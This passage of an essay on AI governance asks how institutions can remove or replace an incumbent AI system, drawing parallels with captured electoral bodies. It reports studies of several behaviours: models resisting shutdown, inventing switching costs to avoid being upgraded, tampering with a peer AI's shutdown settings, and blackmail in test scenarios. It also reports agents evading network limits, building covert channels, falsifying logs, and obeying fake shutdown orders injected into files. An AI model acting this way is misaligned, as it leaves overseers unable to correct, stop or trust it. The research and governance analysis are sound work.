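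A Google DeepMind team then rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 episodes of each version. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that, with the original wording, the model complied at once in only 7 per cent of episodes, though this strict standard also counted it as failing if it first tried to save its answers. Compliance rose to 84 per cent when the prompt warned the model that it must allow a shutdown, and to 100 per cent when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. It stayed at 100 per cent when the team told the model that they would wipe it and that a newer model would replace it. Even with no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent. When the prompt made the priority of shutdown equally clear to o3 and o4-mini, they made no attempt to avoid it in 500 runs.

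The DeepMind team attributed the behavior to ambiguity about which instruction took priority, and concluded that the test was poor evidence of a survival drive. Palisade largely agrees about the cause, and called its paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post replied that this is the behavior the instrumental argument describes, because the models reasoned that shutdown would stop them finishing the task, and a clear instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. Another commenter distinguished between a model that protects its current task and one that training has left inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. Protection of the current task is enough to explain the results.

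Even the narrower explanation, that models resist shutdown in order to finish their task, is a problem for an institution. In another version of the DeepMind test, the shutdown notice arrived after the model had handed in its answers, and every model complied. A benefits office can't wait until its AI system has finished all the work before replacing it, because new claims keep arriving. Political leaders also often cite unfinished work as a reason to stay for another term.

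### Advice on whether to upgrade

An office is probably more likely to ask an AI system whether an upgrade is worth the trouble than to give it a chance to blackmail someone. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models answer that question in 1,000 invented scenarios. Each scenario gave test scores for an installed system and a slightly better candidate. The model answered twice, once as the installed system and once as the candidate. The researchers counted it as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the installed system when playing that role but replacing it when playing the candidate, given identical scores.

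Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4, 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, 20.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When models were in the role of the installed system, they often cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when they were in the role of the candidate. Explicitly telling one Qwen model to accept replacement reduced its rate from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent.

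These rates probably overstate self-preservation. The prompt assigned each model a role, and a person assigned one side of a debate would argue for it too. In about half the scenarios, the candidate also led by less than two percentage points, and when the lead was that small, models with no role often preferred to keep the old system as well. However, Migliarini and colleagues found that across all the scenarios, models playing the candidate answered much as they did with no role, while the most biased models answered differently when playing the installed system. This suggests that the prospect of replacement had an effect beyond that of being assigned a role.

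A low rate doesn't mean the model gives good advice. In a separate test with real benchmark scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival in at least half of trials, including rivals with lower scores. An office that followed its advice could end up with a worse system.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines shutdown avoidance as arguing against removal on practical-sounding grounds, including transition risk and the loss of institutional memory. These problems are often real, and nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a warning about them is honest. An office considering a replacement therefore needs an estimate of its switching cost from someone other than the AI system it would replace.

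Models may also protect each other. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes a study in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models instructions that would lead to the shutdown of another AI. All seven protected the other AI in some runs without being told to, and in one test Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown settings 99.7 per cent of the time, according to AI Productivity's *Berkeley Study*. That figure is a poor guide to how the other six models behave. The researchers suggested that the models may be copying human loyalty from their training data or have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Either tendency would matter to an institution that uses one model to judge or decommission another.

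### Do the results survive better controls?

Sceptics say the models in these experiments were acting out a story, and Kutasov and colleagues partly agree. They think Claude read the blackmail prompt as the start of a drama and behaved as AI systems do in fiction. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. But a model playing a part can still send a blackmail email, and an office sets up much the same story when it gives its AI system a name, a mission and access to staff messages.

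Awareness of being in a test could bias the results in either direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of the episodes where it failed to comply, and in 89 per cent of the failures that came after a warning to comply. A model that resists because it treats the notice as part of a puzzle might well behave better in a real office. But a model that recognises a test may also look safer than it is. In the upgrade experiment, telling a Qwen reasoning model that it was in an evaluation lowered its rate from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent.

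*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, addresses several of the objections. The researchers inserted a request to stop at different points in 100 tasks from two programming benchmarks and 50 recorded sessions of real developers at work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

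With this check available, agents failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one benchmark, 3.6 per cent on the other and 1.4 per cent on the developers' sessions. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at or below 0.3 per cent throughout. The researchers also ran the benchmark tasks without the signature, and tried hiding fake shutdown requests in the files that the agents were reading. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the higher rate:

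| Model | Kept working, signature available | Kept working, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

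When orders to stop had no signature, Fable 5 appeared to resist them and Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to obey. But Gemini also stopped for most of the fake orders, so anyone able to insert a sentence into a file could halt an agency's work. Some of this apparent resistance is reasonable caution, and giving the models a way to verify the order removed nearly all of the apparent resistance in most of them.

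Some resistance remained in the developers' sessions, where 60.8 per cent of failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. These failures made up just under 1 per cent of all tests in that setting. Only Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek failed there. The most common stated reason was that the task came first, although in nearly a fifth of failures the agent agreed to stop and then chose to postpone. Awareness of the test is a weaker explanation here, because two AI judges found these transcripts about as test-like as transcripts of real use.

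Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would score as fully compliant if it talked its operator out of ever sending the request. Their requests also asked an agent to drop one job, which is less than permanently giving way to a successor. Newer models have come out since, and OpenAI's revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

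### Training models to accept correction

Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude 4's blackmail mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and included few examples of how to behave when it could use tools and act alone. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but this reduced its misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also included the AI's ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

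Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked just as well and carried over better to other tests. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), together with stories of AI behaving well, reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the improved training, scored zero on the whole set of tests.

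That zero is good news, but Kutasov and colleagues rightly don't treat it as proof that the problem is gone. They found that training a model on near-copies of a test lowers its misconduct score on that test without reducing misconduct in broader audits. An institution choosing a model should therefore ask whether the developer trained it on the scenarios in the safety report.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution under which Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that no one has noticed. Anthropic is therefore trying to produce the kind of agent that Thorstad's objection relies on, one that takes a request to stop as a reason to stop.

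Another approach is to train agents to be indifferent to how long they run. Cullen and colleagues did this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Thorstad objects that such an agent performs worse whenever more time would let it do more good, because it is as likely to pick a short run with few coins as a long run with many. This worse performance may be acceptable for an AI system in a public office, since how long the system stays in use is the institution's decision anyway.

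### Does a gentler retirement help?

Anthropic also tries to make retirement less objectionable to the models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model at retirement and record its preferences, without promising to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who had grown attached to particular models.

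Claude Opus 3, which retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full deprecation process (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that paying users can still use it and that it has a weekly essay newsletter. The commentator Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's commitments went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs.

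These measures are partly meant to improve safety. A model that loses less by being retired has less reason to resist, much as a secure retirement might make a president readier to leave office. Anthropic cites fictional tests in which Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to use ethical means to argue against being replaced, and used unethical ones only when the scenario left it no other option. It also objected more when its replacement did not share its values.

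Keeping a model's weights could plausibly make it less likely to resist replacement, but this depends on what the model is trying to protect. Keeping them helps only if it raises *P*, the value to the model of being out of service. An archived copy has some value to a model that cares about its own survival, but none to a model that wants to finish a task, because an archived copy does no work. Most of the experiments suggest that models resist because of unfinished tasks. If that is the main motive, handing the work over properly to a successor should reduce resistance more than archiving the weights does.

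There is little direct evidence. In the upgrade experiment, telling a Qwen model that its replacement was a fine-tuned version of itself lowered its self-preservation rate from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent, and calling the replacement a competitor raised it to 81.4. The reasoning version's rate fell further, from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent, but its results varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is uncertain. DeepMind's test counts slightly against the claim, since the model did not resist the threat of being wiped once its instructions were clear. None of these experiments compared models that expected their weights to survive with models that expected deletion, though that comparison would be easy to run.

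Archiving weights costs Anthropic little and does not hinder a customer who has cut off the model's access. The interviews need more care, because Anthropic makes a point of asking retiring models how they would prefer future models to be developed and deployed. If the company began to act on the answers, a retiring model would gain some influence over its successor, and someone would have to work out which of its recommendations were good advice and which were self-interested.

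## Who has the power to remove the system

Even if a model fully accepts being replaced, somebody still has to replace it. That person needs the legal power to order the removal and the practical means to carry it out, and institutions often give these to different people. The director of the imaginary benefits office can sign an order ending the use of its AI system, but has to wait for the supplier's engineers if only they can close the system's accounts. The office's database administrator might be able to cut the system off in a minute but have no right to do it.

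*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control means that people can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Toyota's production lines combine the two, because any worker can pull a cord that stops the whole factory and nobody may punish them for it.

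OpenAI had full authority over its own test agents in 2026 and still had trouble stopping them. Between May and July, agents in its internal evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated across runs meant to stay separate. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents were using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Some agents also falsified their own activity logs, so people can't rely on a system's own logs to confirm that it has stopped.

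Officials can also hold back even when they have the power and the means to act. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask organisations to show that someone has used or tested their power to stop a system under independent observation, or to admit that nobody has. They don't treat the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can mean either vigilant supervision or poor control earlier.

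### How incumbents capture electoral bodies

The nearest political equivalent of a removal authority is an electoral commission. Voters decide whether a government leaves office, but the commission typically registers candidates, hears complaints and declares the result. A government that controls the commission can make itself much harder to remove while still holding elections on schedule.

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its small ally, the KDNP, governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, usually with two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Parliament elects seven members of the National Election Commission to nine-year terms by a two-thirds majority. The current members' terms run until September 2031, according to *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. Each party with a group in parliament sends one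 more member, but under a 2022 amendment, parties without a group can send only a non-voting member. This rule applied to TISZA, the main challenger, in 2026.

The commission's procedures gave the governing parties a further advantage. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the international mission that observed the election, reports that only the commission's president could draft its decisions. In complaints and appeals, members approved every ruling the president proposed, except for a few changes to penalties. The commission refused to consider half of the cases that arose before the election, on technical grounds that observers often found questionable. Its rulings on the rest mostly favoured Fidesz or went against the opposition.

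Appeals were only a partial remedy. Higher bodies often overturned the commission's decisions. But Hispán heard that in several cases about public broadcasters, the Constitutional Court annulled supreme court judgments that had found violations. Fidesz's majorities had also chosen key members of that court.

In 2024, Hungary's parliament redrew more than a third of the single-member constituencies and moved two seats from Budapest to the surrounding county. Population changes had made some revision necessary, but no independent body drew the new map, and 20 of the 106 constituencies still differed from the average size by more than 10 per cent. In June 2025, ten months before the election, parliament abolished limits on campaign spending, which favoured the party with the most money.

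Some of these rules disadvantaged any newcomer, without having to be aimed at a particular one. Fidesz cannot have had TISZA in mind when it took away the votes of outside parties' delegates in 2022, because TISZA emerged as a force only in 2024. An agency could unintentionally disadvantage every rival of its AI system in the same way by requiring any replacement to have run for three years in a similar agency.

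In June 2023 Venezuela's comptroller general, Elvis Amoroso, announced a 15-year ban from public office for María Corina Machado, the opposition's strongest candidate. Two months later Amoroso became head of the National Electoral Council, and after the July 2024 election he declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner. The Carter Center withdrew its observers two days after the vote, citing the security situation and the council's refusal to provide transparent results (Carter Center, 2025). Almost seven months later the council had still not published results by polling station. Caracas Chronicles' *The Carter Center Says Goodbye with a Damning Verdict* (2025) reports that the head of the observer mission publicly displayed copies of official tallies that pointed to a victory for the opposition's Edmundo González.

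Governments can also weaken an electoral body by cutting its funding. Mexico's Congress cut the National Electoral Institute's budget before a 2022 national vote on removing President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and the institute held the vote with about a third of the usual polling stations. López Obrador had wanted the vote and won it easily, so the shortage was not why he stayed in office. But the institute was still legally required to run the vote after losing much of its ability to do so.

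The backers of an AI system could do much the same to a review board, even if the system itself did nothing. They could fill the board with people from the programme under review, let only the chair draft decisions, or give it no money for tests.

### Why Orbán lost

TISZA won the election of April 12, 2026, with 53.2 per cent of the list vote against 38.6 per cent for Fidesz and its ally. Turnout was almost 80 per cent, a record. Orbán conceded that night, and Péter Magyar, TISZA's leader, became prime minister in May.

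Observers in Hungary gave positive ratings to the voting at 99 per cent of the polling stations they visited and to virtually all the counts. Fidesz had tilted the campaign, the constituency map and the complaints procedure in its own favour, but the votes still decided who governed. In Venezuela the government also controlled the announcement of the result, and González never took office.

The electoral rules that favoured Fidesz also helped its challenger, TISZA, once TISZA was far enough ahead. Hungary's system gives extra seats to the largest party, whichever it is. In 2022, Fidesz won 135 of the 199 seats with 54 per cent of the list vote. In 2026, TISZA won 141 seats with 53 per cent, including 96 of the 106 constituencies. An incumbent that writes rules to enlarge its own majority may also enlarge its opponent's if it loses.

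Hungary is only one case, though, and conditions there were unusually bad for the incumbent. The economy had stagnated, inflation had been exceptionally high, a scandal over a pardon had damaged the government, and most of the opposition had united behind one party. TISZA's lead was so large that we cannot infer from the result whether a two-point lead would have been enough. Hispán also rejects the idea that the opposition's victory makes the uneven conditions acceptable.

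The political scientist Adam Przeworski counted national elections from 1788 to 2008 and found that incumbents lost only about one in five (*Crises of Democracy*, 2019). Over the same period, political power changed hands through 544 elections and 577 coups. Some incumbents won because voters liked them, and many of the older elections offered little real choice, so the count doesn't measure manipulation. But it suggests that regular votes alone don't make removal likely.

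The last step in removing an AI system is to revoke its credentials and confirm that its work has moved elsewhere. This step is the equivalent of the vote count in an election. A biased review board can delay removal, but backers who control the last step can prevent it even after they have lost the argument. An agency may be easier to capture than a country in this respect. Hungary had eight million voters who could overrule the people Fidesz had appointed, while the only person above an agency's review board may be the director who bought the system.

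Removing an incumbent does not repair the institutions it captured. US forces seized Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026) reports that in late October she promised elections under a "revamped" electoral authority. She set no date, according to La Prensa's *Delcy Rodríguez anuncia que habrá elecciones en Venezuela con autoridad electoral renovada* (2026). The same month, parliament swore in the civil-society members of a committee that assesses candidates for judgeships. Montero's *Parlamento de Venezuela juramenta a miembros de la sociedad civil* reports that a watchdog group said two of those members had ties to Maduro's political movement. An agency that removes its AI system but keeps the board that protected it may find the next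 system just as hard to remove.

### Does formal independence help?

To prevent capture, many countries have made their electoral commissions legally independent of the government, but research comparing countries doesn't clearly show that this works. In *When Guardians Matter Most* (2015), Carolien van Ham and Staffan Lindberg report that earlier case studies and regional comparisons in new democracies tended to find that independent commissions improved elections, while worldwide comparisons found no effect or even a negative one. They argue that the effect depends on the type of regime and the quality of its administration.

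Part of the explanation may be that countries adopt independent commissions because people distrust their elections. Denmark's interior ministry helps to run its elections, and few Danes worry about it. Simply comparing countries with and without independent commissions would then make the commissions look worse than they are, much as hospitals look dangerous if you count only the deaths in them.

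A body can also be legally independent but politically controlled. Hungarian law required the commission's elected members to have no party affiliation, but they regularly voted in a bloc with Fidesz's delegates. Independence can also decline over time. In Africa and Latin America, presidents who evade term limits through the courts tend to hold their next election under a less autonomous electoral body.

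In *Getting Away with Foul Play?* (2017), Birch and van Ham compared elections around the world, examining courts, the media and civil society as well as electoral commissions. They found that one strong overseer could partly compensate for weakness in the others. An institution that doubts its review board might therefore gain more from giving a second body the power to act than from rewriting the board's statute.

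Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension. They also describe how NASA uses a separate team, with its own managers and budget, to check software whose failure could endanger astronauts. In an agency with an AI system, a review board might have independent managers and money but lack people who can examine the model, and would then have to accept what the supplier told it.

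### Who can stop a public AI system today

In the United States, federal agencies are responsible for stopping their own AI systems under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for these systems, such as testing, monitoring and human oversight, and must stop using any that they can't bring up to standard. The head of each agency appoints a chief AI officer, who can waive a practice in writing.

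One ground for waiving a required practice is that it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The systems most likely to qualify are those the agency depends on, so dependence can become a legal reason to keep a system that would otherwise have to be removed. The chief AI officers who grant these waivers also have a conflicting role, because the White House described them as advocates for AI. An agency could also escape the strict rules without changing the system by calling its output advice, even if staff nearly always follow it.

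Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, a commentary by the lawyer Arthur Sidney, argues that agencies still haven't settled who can suspend a system once staff rely on it. Sidney wants someone inside each agency to be able to halt or narrow its use without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. He also wants contracts to secure access to logs, notice of changes and the right to intervene. The gap he describes is plausible, but he doesn't count how many agencies lack this authority or these contract terms.

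The European Union's AI Act divides the power between people inside and outside the organisation. Suppliers must build high-risk systems so that human overseers can interrupt them, for example with a stop button. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties until December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as welfare and policing, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

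Outside the organisation, national market surveillance authorities can investigate a system that presents a risk and order the supplier or user to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. If nobody complies, the authorities can restrict or ban the system themselves. The Act requires them to be independent and to have enough money and expertise, but national governments designate and fund them. A government that uses an AI system to run its welfare offices therefore also sets the budget of the authority that could ban the system.

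Courts and legislatures can also end a system's use. In February 2020, about two years after campaigners brought the case, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using SyRI. In 2019, San Francisco's legislators banned city departments from using facial recognition. A legislature can do this without proving that a particular product is faulty, so it depends less on the supplier's evidence than any of the other authorities do.

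| Authority | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it needs from the system's users or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chief AI officer | Head of the agency | The agency | Test results and monitoring reports |
| EU market surveillance authority | National government | National government | Technical documents and, if necessary, source code |
| Human overseer under the EU Act | Organisation using the system | The same organisation | Instructions and a working stop control |
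| Court | Varies by country | The state | Evidence from both sides |
| Legislature | Voters | The state, through a budget it approves | Reports and testimony from agencies |

The human overseer can act fastest but is the least independent. An employee who presses the stop button may have to explain the resulting backlog to a manager. Pressing it also leaves the contract, the accounts and the stored data in place. A court is much harder for a supplier to capture but may take years. No authority in the table is both quick and independent, which is a reason to give powers to more than one of them.

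### One authority, several, or an automatic stop

Before a rocket launch, the controller asks each station in turn whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer this as a model for AI, because nobody has to win an argument to stop the launch. Requiring several authorities to agree before an AI system is removed protects better against mistaken removals but makes the system easier to defend.

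Suppose each authority has a 60 per cent chance of acting in a year when the system ought to go, and a 5 per cent chance of acting in a year when it ought to stay. If there are three authorities and they judge independently, the results depend heavily on how many must agree:

| Rule | Acts when it should | Acts when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| One authority alone | 60% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 14% |
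| Two of three | 65% | 0.7% |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% |

With these invented figures, it is better to let any one of the three authorities act if a mistaken removal would do little harm. If it would stop pension payments, a mistaken removal in one year out of seven is far too often. The benefit of having three authorities also depends on their independence. If all three read the same report from the incumbent system, they will tend to miss the same problems and may be little better than one.

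A compromise is to let any one authority suspend the system for a short time but require two to remove it permanently. The institution then has to decide whether the system restarts if the suspension expires before a second authority reaches a decision. Restarting automatically lets the system's backers keep it by delaying the review, while leaving it off lets opponents use delay to keep it off. Where a tested fallback exists, staying off seems the better default, because the people who want the system then have a reason to finish the review.

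Authorities also need powers short of removal. Bank supervisors can ask a question, then issue a warning or an order, and withdraw a licence only as a last step. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that supervisors use the milder powers far more often than the strongest one. A board that can only remove a system or leave it alone will probably leave it alone, since most faults don't seem to justify removal. But the milder powers work only if people believe the strongest one might follow.

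If suspension is automatic, nobody has to find the courage to order it during a crisis. Stock exchanges, for instance, halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance. An agency could similarly suspend its AI system whenever appeals tribunals overturn more than, for example, 5 per cent of its refusals in a month. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose giving every AI agent a named owner and an expiry date. They cite a survey done for a company that sells control tools, in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in use, while only a fifth had any procedure for retiring old ones. The company has an interest in the result, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the figures as rough.

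Automatic rules move human judgement to an earlier stage but don't remove it, because someone still has to choose the threshold, measure the result and confirm that the system has crossed the threshold. People who favour the system may try to influence the choice of threshold, just as Fidesz changed the rules before the campaign. Outsiders could also trigger an automatic stop on purpose, for example if a rival supplier encouraged a flood of complaints. And because a stop can happen at any hour, the fallback has to work even when staff are not on duty.

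### When easy removal becomes a weapon

Officials who can easily remove a system for good reasons can also remove it for bad ones. They might want to punish its supplier, as Anthropic accused the Pentagon of doing in their litigation over Claude, or to get rid of a system that refuses improper orders.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* describes an executive who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. With human staff, the executive would have to persuade many officers to apply the rules selectively and give consistent reasons, and some of them might leak the plan. An AI system that handled the cases would be far more obedient. But if the agency's model refused to help, it would obstruct the plan much as reluctant officers would, and an executive with the power to remove it quickly could replace it with one that complied.

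Hungary's new government faces a similar problem with officials appointed under Orbán. Magyar's party has the two-thirds majority it needs to rewrite the constitution, and within 100 days he was forcing out Orbán's allies, up to the state president. Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, describes this as beating Orbán's system with its own weapons. Leaving every appointee in place could allow some to obstruct an elected government until 2031, but dismissing them all would set a precedent for the next party to win two-thirds of the seats. Hispán recommends reviewing long-term appointments through lawful, transparent procedures that avoid arbitrary dismissals.

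US administrative law has long dealt with a similar tension, because courts must restrain agencies that know more than they do without taking over the agencies' work. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from this law for handing decisions to AI, and several apply just as well to taking decisions away. A court that cannot judge whether an agency made the right technical choice can still check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, and the court will not accept justifications invented afterwards.

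One case Caputo cites concerned the removal of a safety rule. In 1981, the US road safety agency scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the agency had not explained its decision properly and sent the matter back. The agency could still have scrapped the rule if it had found adequate reasons. The power to remove an AI system needs this kind of restraint, but the ruling came about 20 months after the agency's decision, and a faulty system could do great harm in that time. A suspension should therefore take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards. The official who orders it might have to give written reasons within five days and get a second authority's agreement within thirty.

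A procedure for removing AI systems is as open to exploitation as the standardised procedures in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, because officials can learn which reasons will pass review. An official who wanted to replace a model because it refused an order could cite cost, and the figures might be correct. Reviewers would be more likely to notice the real reason if the agency recorded the orders its system refused and an outside body automatically examined any removal soon after a refusal.

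Protecting the system from removal whenever it had refused an order would go too far. Every system in use refuses some orders, so its supplier could present an ordinary replacement as retaliation. The models that invented switching costs when asked about their own upgrades might be just as good at inventing principled reasons for refusing. If an official gives an unlawful order, the institution can and should discipline the official without giving the system a right to stay.

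Mistakenly suspending a system is also easier to undo than mistakenly dismissing a person. If the agency has kept its settings and data, and the supplier still offers the model, the system can return in the same condition. A system that stays too long may become harder to replace. These are reasons to make suspension easy and permanent removal slower. However, even a few weeks' suspension may be long enough for an official to do harm, for instance by striking opponents' supporters off the electoral roll before a vote. To guard against this, staff who can themselves refuse an order should take over such work during a suspension, and the official who suspended the system should not be able to choose a replacement model.

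## Judging the system on evidence it does not control

A review board can have independent managers and a secure budget and still reach the wrong decision, because its evidence comes from the system under review. In the imaginary benefits office, the AI system logs every claim, drafts the monthly performance report and forecasts next year's backlog. These records and forecasts can make the system look better than it is, even if nobody falsifies a number.

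Suppose the system decides 10,000 claims a month and wrongly refuses 400 of them. It logs those refusals as correct, because if it could detect the mistakes, it probably would not have made them. The records show a mistake only when the claimant appeals and wins. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants wins an appeal, the monthly report shows 40 errors, or 0.4 per cent of claims, when the true rate is 4 per cent.

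The reported figures can improve while the service gets worse. If the system starts passing difficult claims to caseworkers, its error rate falls because the caseworkers now make those errors. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate down by refusing sicker patients. A forecast can also lead to the evidence that appears to confirm it. When the system predicts fraud in one district, investigators spend their time there and find more fraud than elsewhere, so the prediction appears as a success in the next report.

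### How a small error changes the decision

In the earlier worked example, a rival was worth 4 million a year more than the incumbent for five years, and switching to it cost 16 million by year 2. Suppose the incumbent's work is really worth 30 million a year and the rival's 34 million. If the incumbent's reports overstate its value by 5 per cent, its work seems to be worth 31.5 million, and the rival's apparent advantage shrinks from 4 million to 2.5 million a year. Over five years that comes to 12.5 million, which is less than the cost of switching, so the office rejects the replacement in year 2 and gives up a net gain of 4 million.

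The error is so damaging because the decision depends on the difference between two large numbers. Delay makes an office more vulnerable to such errors. In year 1, when switching cost 11 million, the office would have switched even with the 5 per cent error. In year 2, overstating the incumbent's value by less than 3 per cent would be enough to stop it from switching.

### How far rulers' figures can drift

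Economists can estimate how much governments exaggerate growth by comparing official GDP with satellite records of light at night, which governments can't easily fake. Lights generally get brighter as an economy grows. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the two in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, and found that reported GDP rose more in autocracies for the same increase in light. He concluded that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so that true growth of 4 per cent would appear as 5.4 per cent.

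Autocracies still had more growth per unit of light after Martínez accounted for possible innocent explanations, including differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistics. Two patterns in the gap are even more convincing. First, it opened up after countries became too rich for a type of foreign aid that goes only to poor ones. Governments stop benefiting from looking poor at that point, but innocent differences in lighting wouldn't depend on eligibility for aid. Second, the gap was concentrated in parts of GDP that rest on government data and that outsiders find hard to check. Still, night lights are a noisy measure, and the method is much more informative about the average autocracy than about any one country's figure for a single year.

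Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that many modern autocrats survive mainly by convincing people that they govern well. In the formal model behind the book, most citizens can't observe whether their leader is competent, so they infer it from their living standards and the news. A smaller group knows the truth, and an incompetent leader has to censor its messages or buy its silence. Propaganda stops working if that group becomes too large to pay off, or if living standards fall so far that nobody believes the good news.

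Guriev and Treisman classified autocrats by how much they relied on violence and how much open opposition and critical media they allowed. Among those who took power in the 1970s, 60 per cent ruled mainly by fear and 13 per cent mainly by managing information. Among those who took power in the 2000s, fewer than 10 per cent ruled mainly by fear and 53 per cent mainly by managing information. These shares depend on the thresholds Guriev and Treisman chose. They are good evidence that autocrats changed their methods, but they don't show how many would have lost power with an honest press.

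In the benefits office, the caseworkers who handle appeals and complaints are the informed group. They may never meet the people who read the monthly report, so nobody has to bribe or censor them. The comparison with rulers is weakest here, because officials who inflate growth usually know they are doing it, whereas the office's report can be wrong by a factor of ten even when everyone involved is honest. Punishing false reports would therefore do little to fix this. The office needs a second source of figures, as the satellites provided for growth.

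### What outside checks achieve

In *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015), Michael Callen and James Long report a simple check on the vote count in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Each polling centre posted its results on site, and officials then sent the tallies on for central counting. Callen and Long photographed the posted tallies and compared them with the figures from the central count. The two should have been identical, but they differed at 78 per cent of the centres where the researchers had photographs.

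They also tested whether the threat of a comparison would deter fraud. At 238 randomly chosen polling centres out of 471, their staff gave the manager a letter saying that they would photograph the tally and check it against the official result. The letters reduced theft of election materials by about 60 per cent and cut votes recorded for politically connected candidates by about 25 per cent.

Callen and Long's check needed only two records of the same thing, one of them copied before officials with a stake in the result could alter it. Nobody had to judge who deserved to win. The benefits office could run a similar check if the appeals tribunal kept its own list of decisions and sent it straight to the review board.

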